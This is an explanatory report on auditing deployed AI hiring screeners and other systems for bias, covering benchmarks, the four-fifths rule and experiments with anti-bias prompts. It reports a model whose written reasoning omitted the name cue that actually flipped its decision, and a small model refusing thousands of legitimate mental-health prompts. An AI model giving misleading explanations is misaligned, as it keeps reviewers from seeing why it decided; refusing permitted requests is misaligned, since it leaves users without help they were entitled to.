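# How organisations that deploy AI can audit it for bias in context and test edge cases to prevent discrimination at scale

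## Developers, deployers and two kinds of discriminatory harm

An organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people can either test the system for bias on its own applicants, patients or residents, or rely on whatever tests the developer ran before selling it. Hospitals, police forces and city governments face this choice, but researchers have documented the problem best in hiring.

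Several organisations contribute to a typical hiring system. A technology company trains a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, and licenses it to other businesses. A software vendor uses the model to build a résumé screener and sells it to an employer. The employer writes the instructions sent to the model with each application, sets the minimum score an application needs to advance, and puts the screener into use. A rejected applicant has no way to tell which of the three organisations caused the rejection.

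The technology company and the vendor are both developers, meaning organisations that build a model or an AI product. A vendor is a developer or reseller that sells the product to others. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on real people. European law makes much the same distinction. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer as the party that uses a system "under its authority". The study counts employers and public bodies that run a system on other people as deployers. An employer that builds its own screener is both a developer and a deployer.

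The configuration is everything the deployer sets around the model: the prompt (the written instructions), the input data, the form of the output, the cut-off score and the step that follows. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gives a simple example. Its prompt casts the model as a hiring manager, supplies one job posting and one candidate profile, and allows only "yes" or "no" in reply. The researchers used the same prompt with fourteen models. An employer might instead ask for a score out of 100, or for a paragraph that a recruiter reads before deciding, and either choice would make a different system from the same model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) mentions anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters use language models without their employer's approval, so an employer may have a system to audit without knowing it.

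### Who can see what

The model's developer holds the training data and can run any test on the model, but it has no contact with the employer's applicants. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes the positions of others in the supply chain. Vendors design the scoring but know little about the contexts in which customers use it. Employers choose the vendor and the settings, but they cannot inspect the vendor's algorithms and often receive only a high-level summary of them. Job platforms may hold the applicant data that an audit needs, with no obligation to share it. Applicants can complain or contest a decision, but without access to the scoring method or the filter, they have little evidence to support their case.

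Discrimination can arise from the way different parties' components and settings combine. Suppose the vendor's parser, the component that turns a résumé into data fields, fails to read some employment dates on foreign résumés. The ranking algorithm deducts two points for a missing date. The employer, unaware of this, has set its cut-off one point above the score those candidates now receive. Each setting looks defensible when its owner checks it alone, but together they exclude people who trained abroad. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe this pattern with a parser, a ranker and an employer's threshold, and add that even after someone notices the result, no party may be able to say which component caused it. They reviewed research and legal texts but took no measurements from a working pipeline, so they can explain how such discrimination can happen but not how often it does.

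US enforcement agencies similarly warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that developers do not always understand or account for the contexts in which others will use their systems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites interviews with 21 developers and vendors of hiring tools, who often described work on diversity and bias as something they added later. The sample is small and mostly American. The review advises deployers to record, for every stage, who can change a score or a filter and how a candidate can contest the data.

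### Two kinds of harm

"Bias" can mean several things, so auditors need to know which harm they are looking for. In 2017 Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach proposed dividing harms into allocative and representational, and most later work has adopted this division (*The Ethics of AI in Education*, 2024). Allocative harm occurs when a group unfairly loses opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or medical care. For example, a screener might send fewer qualified women than equally qualified men to interview. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans, misdescribes or leaves out a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites image-tagging systems that systematically label pictures of female doctors "nurse".

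The two kinds of harm require different evidence. An auditor can find evidence of allocative harm by counting rejected applicants. But Katzman and colleagues argue that representational harm damages the standing of a whole group and so affects all its members, including people who had no contact with the system.

One output can cause both kinds of harm. For example, the screener might also write a short summary of each candidate for the recruiter, and change a woman's "led a team of twelve" to "supported a team". The summary misdescribes her in a stereotyped way, and if the recruiter passes her over because of it, she also loses the job. Gizmodo's report on a 2017 lecture by Crawford made the same connection for search results and online advertisements, citing researcher Latanya Sweeney's argument that misrepresentation online can have economic consequences.

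According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford went further in that lecture and placed representational harm at the root of all allocative harm. That seems too strong, because the parser that drops foreign dates involves no stereotype but still prevents people from getting interviews.

Researchers have also tended to assume the link between the two harms rather than test it. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Several of the others cited imagined effects on résumé filtering without measuring them. More recent hiring experiments do record yes-or-no decisions, but a deployer still makes the same untested assumption if it takes a vendor's report on stereotyped language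 as evidence about who gets hired.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

A protected group is a group of people whom the law protects from discrimination based on a characteristic they share. For employment in the United States, the 2024 joint statement listed race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 or over), disability and genetic information.

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination against such a group, which *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) defines. Disparate treatment means decisions that intentionally disadvantage the group, while disparate impact means a practice that looks neutral but has discriminatory effects. An employer that writes "prefer candidates under 40" into the prompt is engaging in disparate treatment. Rejecting everyone with a career gap of more than six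 months may have a disparate impact if more women than men have such gaps.

Disparate impact matters for AI because a model can produce unequal results that nobody intended. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons the employer cannot adequately explain. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, would ask whether any screening device measures what the job requires. Equal outcomes also do not prove equal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another. The two biases cancel in the totals, but individuals still face different rules.

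The usual measure of impact is simple arithmetic. Say 100 men and 100 women apply, and the screener passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system passes on, here 50% for men and 40% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

40% ÷ 50% = 0.8

Federal guidelines have included a rule of thumb for this number, the four-fifths rule, since 1978. Under the current text (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer's intention. The women's rate in the example is exactly four-fifths of the highest rate, so it does not fall below the threshold. Had the screener passed 39 women, the ratio would have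 been 0.78, and the employer would have had to explain the difference.

One applicant's result should not determine whether a selection process is fair, and the guidelines allow for that. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. The guidelines cover only race, sex and ethnic group, so they set no threshold for age or disability. If the whole selection process for a job shows no adverse impact, agencies do not usually expect the employer to examine each component. A screener could therefore reject qualified women for years if interviewers later in the process happened to select enough of the remaining women to balance the final result.

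The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw them was under White House review by October. But disparate impact is also grounded in statute, and the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Even if the guidelines are withdrawn, the ratio remains useful for describing what a system does.

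### What an audit is

An audit checks a system's behaviour against a stated criterion and records the evidence. A contextual audit checks the system as configured for one particular use, with the people, inputs and decisions involved in that use. For the employer above, that means testing the system with its own prompt and cut-off, on résumés like those it receives.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run on any model to compare results. Benchmarks are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they measure harm less directly. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) acknowledges that a benchmark of performance differences between groups does not directly measure real-world outcomes. It offers one because such tests are easier to build and because performance differences might be expected to lead to harm later.

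Many published studies fall somewhere between the two. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) started from 14 real job descriptions in five sectors of the Indian labour market. For each, the researchers wrote a baseline résumé with exactly the required qualifications, so a sound screener should shortlist all 14. They expanded these into a set of 210 résumés and ran each one through four models 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. This is far closer to real use than a general benchmark, but the researchers chose the models and the set-up, and no employer's applicants were involved.

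A certifier attests that a product met a standard when it was examined. The certification then goes with the product to every customer, including those whose settings the certifier never saw. In *Understanding Adverse Impact*, The Predictive Index, which sells hiring assessments, warns its clients that many people think a test can be "EEOC Compliant", when the guidelines concern how an employer uses the test and with what effect. The company has an interest in saying this because it moves responsibility to the customer, but it is right about the guidelines, which apply to the "use of any selection procedure".

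An audit can supply evidence in a disparate-impact case but cannot decide it. The plaintiff first has to show that a particular procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer can win such a case with an impact ratio of 0.7 or lose it with a ratio of 0.85.

### Edge cases

A system can perform well on average and still fail particular people every time. An edge case is an unusual but realistic input, person or circumstance on which such a system may fail. The term covers two situations that need different tests.

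Some inputs are rare for everybody, such as a résumé scanned upside down or a candidate whose only employer has changed its name twice. Failures on these inputs are a nuisance and sometimes an injustice, but they affect people more or less at random, and the same person will probably pass screening at the next firm.

Other inputs are rare in the whole pool but common within a small group. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which headscarves altered the personality scores that video-interview software gave to candidates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants wear a headscarf, and the software misjudges all 100 and nobody else. Its accuracy is 99% overall but zero for those applicants, and a woman who wears a headscarf every day will face the same error at every employer that uses the software. Candidates with a single name, or with a speech pattern associated with a particular disability,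 can be in the same position. Such groups are easy to overlook, and the smaller the group, the harder it is to tell bias from chance.

A tester can find many inputs of the upside-down kind by generating odd files in bulk. Finding the others requires knowing who the applicants are and what is normal for them. An employer in a town with a large Somali community ought to know this, while a developer with customers in forty countries may well not. This is the best reason to expect audits by deployers to help, but it does not show that they do. An audit helps only if it finds a failure that the developer's tests missed and the deployer then changes the system or stops using it, so that fewer people are harmed.

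## Why a developer's bias test does not settle how a system behaves in use

Before releasing a language model, a developer usually runs it on one or more bias benchmarks and publishes the scores. An employer that buys a résumé screener built on the model may find such a score in the vendor's documents. Critics of these tests argue that bias depends on how a model is used, because the same model may treat groups alike in one task and differently in another. If they are right, the employer cannot rely on the score alone to judge the screener.

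*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) defines a use case as a model paired with a population of prompts, which are the inputs the model receives in that use. A tester can draw a representative sample from this population. For example, the population might be a hospital's clinical notes, each with an instruction to summarise it. A second hospital that uses the same model on different notes has a different use case, so a bias test at the first hospital may be a poor guide to how the model behaves at the second.

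The evidence supports the claim that a benchmark score cannot replace a test of the actual use. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that nothing about a model's bias carries over from one use to another, which would make developers' tests almost useless.

### What developers test

The usual test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) describes as the standard for evaluating fairness in language models. It uses short multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, in nine categories that include age, disability, religion and nationality. Some questions omit the facts needed to answer them, and a model scores badly if it relies on a stereotype instead. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, object that this is far from ordinary use. For example, few people would ask a model to guess whether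 an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths.

A model may also score well on BBQ for reasons other than low bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. The ranking by BBQ accuracy resembled the rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. A model's BBQ score may therefore rise because the model has become better at working out what a question does and does not state. That skill is useful, but an employer can learn little from it about who will get an interview. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

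The scores also depend on details unrelated to fairness. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, changed only the layout of the answer options and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. These changes moved one model's bias score for physical appearance from 0.122 to almost zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, and changed the ranking of the models tested.

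### Benchmarks compared with realistic writing tasks

Lum and colleagues were early to compare benchmarks directly with realistic tasks. They studied bias about gender and occupation in seven models from Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Flan-PaLM families, all now several generations old.

One benchmark task used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The model had to work out whom "he" meant, and then do the same with "she". The researchers measured how much more probability the model gave the right answer when the sentence fitted the stereotype than when it did not. The other task supplied a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of a male and a female word coming next. One measure from this task was the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, and the other was the overall lean towards men or women.

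For the realistic tasks, the researchers asked the same models to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to enter an occupation, profiles of imaginary product users, and short exercises for people learning English. They covered 40 occupations and generated at least 30 texts for each. They used the pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman, so that they could calculate the same three measures.

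Among the three Llama-2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on every benchmark measure. But on three writing tasks, each scored on three measures, it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random.

Three models from one family are weak evidence, although the Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. The writing tasks also gave conflicting results, so a developer could not solve the problem by replacing the sentence puzzles with a test based on bedtime stories.

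Bouchard, a researcher at the US health company CVS Health, ran a larger comparison. The 2026 version of the paper covers five models and five prompt populations, with about 25,000 responses for each combination of model and population. Two populations came from a widely used toxicity benchmark: 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text and 1,000 non-toxic ones. The third consisted of 1,000 dialogues for the model to summarise, which is close to something a deployer might do. The fourth contained prompts that express a stereotype and ask whether the model agrees, and the fifth contained open-ended prompts that differ only in the group they mention. Automatic classifiers flagged toxic and stereotyped responses.

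The table gives the share of responses that the classifiers flagged for the two benchmark populations and the summaries.

| Model | Toxic: provocative prompts | Toxic: summaries | Stereotyped: provocative prompts | Stereotyped: non-toxic prompts | Stereotyped: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.3% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1% | 0.1% | 14.7% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
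| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.5% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 3.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5% | 0.1% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 8.9% |

A company considering GPT-4o for summarising conversations might reject it because 18.1% of its benchmark responses contained toxic text, even though the rate in its summaries rounds to zero. If the company looked instead at the benchmark's non-toxic prompts, it would find stereotypes in 2.9% of responses and expect few in the summaries, but the rate there was three times as high.

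Whether the benchmark understates stereotyping in summaries depends on which half of it the company uses. GPT-4o's stereotype rate on the provocative prompts was close to its rate in summaries, but the other four models had higher rates on those prompts than in summaries. The benchmark's error therefore had no consistent direction that a deployer could correct for. The benchmark was also a poor guide to choosing a model, because GPT-4o had the lowest stereotype rate of the five on provocative prompts but tied for the highest in summaries.

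The choice of model affects the results of a bias test, but the choice of prompts usually affects them more. In Bouchard's results, a single model's stereotype rate differed by about 17 percentage points between its best and worst prompt populations, while the five models differed by about 7 points on a typical population. Bouchard concludes that results "consistently" vary more between populations for one model than between models on one population. This is true on average, but "consistently" is too strong. On the provocative prompts, toxicity ranged from 18.1% to 64.5% between models, a wider spread than GPT-4o had across all five populations.

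The design probably exaggerates this difference, because some of the prompt populations were designed to provoke bad output and few deployers would have prompts like them. All five populations are academic datasets or templates, not a company's own inputs. The stereotype classifier also scores only the response, so it may flag an accurate summary of a conversation that contained a stereotyped remark. Bouchard checked examples by hand and found no systematic failure, but did not measure the classifiers' error rates.

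### Anti-bias instructions in a résumé test

Unlike the writing experiments, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested decisions about people, in this case whether to interview them. It also tested a safeguard that any employer can add for free, an instruction in the prompt not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that such instructions worked.

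The researchers took 111 real résumés from the information technology sector and made versions of each with names and pronouns that suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. Any two versions of the same résumé form a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that differ only in a cue to group membership. The researchers asked the model whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One explicitly prohibited favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them.

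In the simple version of the test, the instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four instructions, the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates was below two percentage points for all seven models.

The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page, as an employer might. With Meta's details, the gap grew to between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reached almost 12 points in Mistral Small, which anyone can download, and nearly 15 points under one of the four instructions. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. The added details had little effect on Gemma-2 27B, which had an average race gap of about 2 points.

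Another realistic addition was a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% of the field. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given Meta's details and told to include a sentence or two of reasoning, its average race gap was close to zero. Adding the top-10% rule raised the gap to about 7 points. A deployer could not have predicted this from the separate parts of the prompt. Asking the model for reasons is not a reliable remedy either, because *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on other hiring tasks, found that doing so tends to increase bias.

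A strict rule can also make a small gap more serious. With the rule and one of the instructions in place, GPT-4o selected 14 of 222 résumés with White names and 28 of 222 with Black names. The gap is only 6.3 points, but the impact ratio is far below four-fifths:

6.3% ÷ 12.6% = 0.5

Claude 4 Sonnet had a larger gap of 7.5 points under the same instruction with Meta's details and no top-10% rule. It accepted 78.3% of White candidates and 85.8% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.91.

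Meta's careers page contains language about people from varied backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gaps. Karvonen and Marks removed that language and found gaps of similar size. The gaps also ran in the same direction when they used text from Palantir, a data analysis company, for a job in Texas. Karvonen and Marks did not establish the cause, but a screener that favours either group because of a name treats equally qualified applicants unequally.

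#### Hidden cues and misleading reasons

Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, the researchers used anonymous résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly White students. A college's name also suggests prestige and region, so the researchers chose colleges of similar standing from the same two areas, Washington and Atlanta. With Meta's details in the prompt, all four downloadable models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, by averages of about 2 to 8 points.

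A recruiter who read the model's reasons would not have noticed the bias either. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning. One of these résumés described about 20 years of technical work, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model called the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it listed much the same strengths but rejected him, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

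The model can write a plausible case for accepting or rejecting a borderline candidate, and its explanation may leave out whatever tipped the decision. Either explanation in a pair would satisfy a reviewer who saw it alone, so an auditor has to compare the decisions within each pair of candidates.

#### A repair inside the model

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about White people, and treated the difference between the averages as the direction in which the model represents race. They did the same for gender. While the model screened résumés, they shifted its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

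The average gap fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. The repair also worked in the college test, even though the race direction came from a separate set of invented scenarios that signalled race in other ways. This result is the best evidence that the models were reacting to race in that test and not just to a college's reputation.

The repair lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. It also raised one model's overall acceptance rate from 54% to 67% when the prompt included Meta's details, a change that would matter to an employer with few interview slots. The method requires the model's weights. An employer that uses GPT or Claude through an online service does not have them, so only the developer could make the change.

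These experiments do not show how large the gap is in any real employer's screener. The prompts had no detailed job description, so the models had little to judge candidates against. A precise list of requirements might have reduced the differences. The tests also covered only two races and two genders. But other research supports the same conclusion. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that a fairness instruction also failed with Japanese résumés, where all five models favoured women. Outside hiring, *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that context logically irrelevant to the task changed the outputs.

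### A benchmark weighted by harm

A developer could respond by building general tests that look more like real use. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 datasets from nine areas of application and tested eight models. For recruitment, it matched résumés to job descriptions and changed only the candidate's identity.

They weighted each area by the harm that a biased output could cause. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. If *s* is a model's fairness score on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and *w* is the dataset's weight, then:

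HALF score = 100 × (sum of *w* × *s*) ÷ (sum of *w*)

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 60.7, but it scored 0.81 on one set of medical questions and 0.28 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations and 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. A hospital or a court would learn much more from the result in its own field than from the overall score.

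Even a test result from the deployer's own field needs interpretation, because a low score can have different causes. One small Llama model scored low on a mental health dataset largely because it refused more than 6,200 prompts, including legitimate ones that contained words such as "teenager". A counselling service for adolescents would need to know whether a model's low score came from refusals like these or from misjudging teenagers.

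The weighted scores rank the models in nearly the same order as their unweighted averages over the 12 datasets. Mekky and colleagues report that weighting substantially changes the ranking, but the "unweighted" scores they print match each model's BBQ score instead of its average.

HALF is a better starting point for a deployer than BBQ alone, because it includes tasks that organisations use models for. But it still relies on its designers' prompts, so if an employer pastes its own culture page into the prompt, HALF scores do not measure the effect on bias.

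### What a developer's test can establish

Developers can fairly reply that they are better placed to test for bias than most of their customers. They can run a test once instead of asking a thousand employers to repeat it, and cover groups that a small employer rarely meets. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a central audit with about 1.9 billion data points from 16 models, 12 tasks and three languages. A firm that hires twenty people a year could not attempt anything similar. Karvonen and Marks used realistic prompts but tested far fewer characteristics than BBQ does.

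A developer can also fix a fault for everyone who uses the model. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* cites studies in which further training reduced a model's gender bias on the BBQ benchmark. There is also some evidence that developers' changes affect hiring decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine of them favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. The researchers think training explains the change, but they did not test this.

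Some tendencies do seem to belong to the model and carry over from one setting to another. Tang and colleagues had models discuss benchmark questions with each other, told some of them that they represented a person of a certain race, gender or age, and recorded which ones changed their answers. Across 8 million transcripts, each model showed its own patterns, which recurred on different benchmarks.

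*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) suggests that developers could also measure and report how easily context shifts a model's behaviour. It varied the period and the audience mentioned in the prompt for 13 models. All of them produced more stereotypes when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030, but changing the audience barely affected some models and moved others by 13 percentage points. An employer about to write its own prompt would learn more from a measure of this sensitivity than from one average score.

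A bad result on a developer's test shows the deployer a particular failure to look for, but not how often it will happen in the deployer's own use, as the toxicity figures for GPT-4o show. A good result means a major fault is less likely on inputs like those in the test. If the developer keeps the questions and layout fixed, the scores can also reveal whether a new version is worse.

The age of the models also limits these findings. Lum and colleagues used models from 2023 or earlier. Bouchard used models from 2024 and 2025, as did Karvonen and Marks. None of these three studies tested the leading models of late 2026. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* includes newer models, but its prompts had no culture text and no top-10% rule, so it cannot show whether those additions still cause gaps. Newer models may still be sensitive to changes in the prompt. On their second benchmark, which included GPT-5.5,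 Tang and colleagues found significant effects of layout in 103 of 104 combinations of model and topic.

An employer should therefore not expect the gaps from 2025 to appear unchanged in a product it buys today, but it can repeat the experiment on that product. With 111 résumés in four versions each, the test requires only 444 yes-or-no decisions per prompt, and the employer can run it again whenever the vendor changes the model.

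## Setting the scope of an audit: the system, the people and the harm

Before an organisation tests an AI system for bias, it has to decide what it is testing, whom the system could harm, and what result would stop the launch. Few organisations do this systematically. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on interviews with developers and deployers in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, although some had looked for bias. The interviews took place before EU law required such assessments.

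The agency recommends describing the system and its purpose, identifying the people it is likely to affect, assessing and reducing the harm, and then deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A bias audit also needs a fixed configuration and a person with the power to act on the result.

Suppose a hospital receives 3,000 applications a year for jobs as healthcare assistants, who wash, feed and move patients. It buys a résumé screener from a vendor and wants to audit the tool before launch.

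### What follows from each output

The screener gives each application a score from 0 to 100. The hospital plans for a recruiter to read every application that scores 70 or more. Applications that score from 50 to 69 will go on a reserve list, and the rest will get an automatic rejection. The hospital should record what happens to each applicant after that. If recruiters never open the reserve list, an applicant who scores 60 has in effect been rejected.

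This step is harder when the consequences happen in another organisation. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed a deployer whose software searches asylum hearings for security-related information. The deployer sends reports to the security authorities but gets no feedback, so it cannot know how an error affects an asylum seeker. The developer of another system, which detects dialects, saw no risk to the right to asylum but later acknowledged that the results might influence the decision. An expert explained that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

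### Fixing the configuration

The hospital then records the versions of the model and the parser, the prompt, the job description, the output format, the order in which applications enter the system and the cut-off scores. A change to any of these can alter who gets an interview.

The first study in *Can AI Judge You?* shows how much the form of the output matters. The researchers removed up to three required qualifications from the 14 baseline résumés, one for each job, or added up to three desirable ones. They then asked the four models for six kinds of judgement: a yes-or-no decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four.

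The table shows for how many of the 14 jobs each model's average judgement fell after three required qualifications were removed from the résumé. The last column gives the cut-off at which each model's scores best matched its own yes-or-no decisions.

| Model | Yes or no | Grade | Score | Best-matching cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 73 |
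| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 73 |

Scores reflected the missing qualifications best, while Nemotron's yes-or-no decisions hardly changed. But this comparison makes scores look better than they are, because it counts a fall of any size, and a lower score affects the applicant only if it crosses the cut-off. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé no longer met three of the requirements. Both versions would pass a cut-off of 53, but only the qualified one would pass the hospital's cut-off of 70. The hospital therefore has to check its cut-off against applications whose merits it already knows.

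The hospital also has to check again if the vendor changes the model. A cut-off of 70 is close to GPT-OSS's standard for a "yes" but much stricter than MiniMax's. If the vendor replaced GPT-OSS with MiniMax and the hospital kept its cut-off, many more applicants might fail without any change in their qualifications.

The models also differed in how often they detected missing requirements. With the checklist, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek, although the models reliably detected added qualifications. For a hospital operations manager job, removing experience with quality and safety processes lowered GPT-OSS's score by an estimated 9 points and Nemotron's by only 0.3.

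In direct comparisons of two candidates, all four models chose the stronger one significantly more often when that person was listed second. When the stronger candidate was listed first, Nemotron and DeepSeek chose that person less than half the time. When the models ranked four candidates, the strongest did best when listed last. If a hospital's software loaded applications alphabetically, this could favour people whose surnames come late in the alphabet, and surnames often differ between ethnic groups.

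The researchers found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting between surnames linked to India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, and other surnames. Some individual pairs of names did get very different scores. GPT-OSS gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, which has a protected-group surname, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. These pairs are poor evidence of caste bias, because the researchers picked them out afterwards and other pairs differed in the opposite direction. But they do suggest that a score can change by more than 20 points for no good reason.

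A separate test used 400 first names associated with five racial or ethnic groups, mostly based on US data. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29. For example, its median score for the same surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. With a cut-off of 80, the surgeon would typically be rejected under a Hispanic man's name and interviewed under a South Asian woman's name.

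The résumés were synthetic and the models were all publicly downloadable, so the figures may not apply to a commercial screener. Experts in the relevant fields agreed with the intended order of the résumés in about 80% of comparisons, so some of the "correct" answers are debatable. But the differences between forms of output are large enough that the hospital should test the one it will use. If its system ranks candidates, the hospital would learn little from testing yes-or-no answers.

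### Who is affected

Only the recruiters will use the screener, but it will affect every applicant. The hospital's list should include people who trained abroad, people who left work to care for a relative, older applicants and disabled applicants. It should also include people who give up because the online form does not work with their screen reader. These people will not appear in the screener's records, so the hospital has to learn about them another way, for example by asking a local disability organisation to try the form. Patients belong on the list too, because a screener that rejects applicants trained abroad may leave the wards with fewer staff who speak patients' languages.

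The hospital cannot rely on complaints to identify the groups it has missed, because people may not know that an AI system is being used. Two deployers of a system that searches for information about asylum seekers' countries told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that applicants do not know it is used. The agency recommends consulting representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

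*Not in My Backyard* (2025) describes one way to do this. Its researchers built software to track public attitudes to homelessness for partners in South Bend, Indiana. The software labels posts about homeless people, who may never see the results. During development, the researchers held monthly meetings that included staff from a non-profit, who helped choose the labels and audit thresholds.

### The harm and the result that would stop the launch

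For each group, the hospital writes down a specific harm and a way to detect it. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study of medical AI conducted with lawyers, advises hospitals that are buying a tool to first require error measures that correspond to concrete harms. For a translation tool, it suggests measuring errors by severity, so that a wrong dose would count more than a clumsy phrase.

One harm the screener could cause is denying a qualified applicant an interview because its parser cannot read a foreign certificate. Another is describing a man's experience of caring for a parent as unemployment. The first harm is mainly allocative and the second is also representational, so counting interviews would not be enough to find both.

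The hospital then sets limits. It might decide not to launch if changing only the name moves more than 2% of test applications across a cut-off. It might also require qualified applicants who trained abroad to pass at at least 90% of the rate for equally qualified local applicants. These limits are judgements about acceptable harm, and the hospital's managers should make them before they see any results. One employer told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". Another had measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new policy or process.

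The hospital should also check that the test will contain enough cases to apply the limits. The South Bend plan samples about 200 items per review for a label that fits 5% of them, which gives about ten positive examples. That is enough for a rough estimate of how common the label is, but if the software missed two of those ten, its true miss rate could be from about 3% to 56%. If 5% of the hospital's applicants trained abroad, a random sample of 200 applications would include only about ten of them, so the hospital should deliberately add more.

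### Who tests and who can act

An audit has little effect if nobody has to respond to it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that accountability requires someone who can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. In the hospital, this person must be able to suspend the screener even if the recruitment department wants to keep it.

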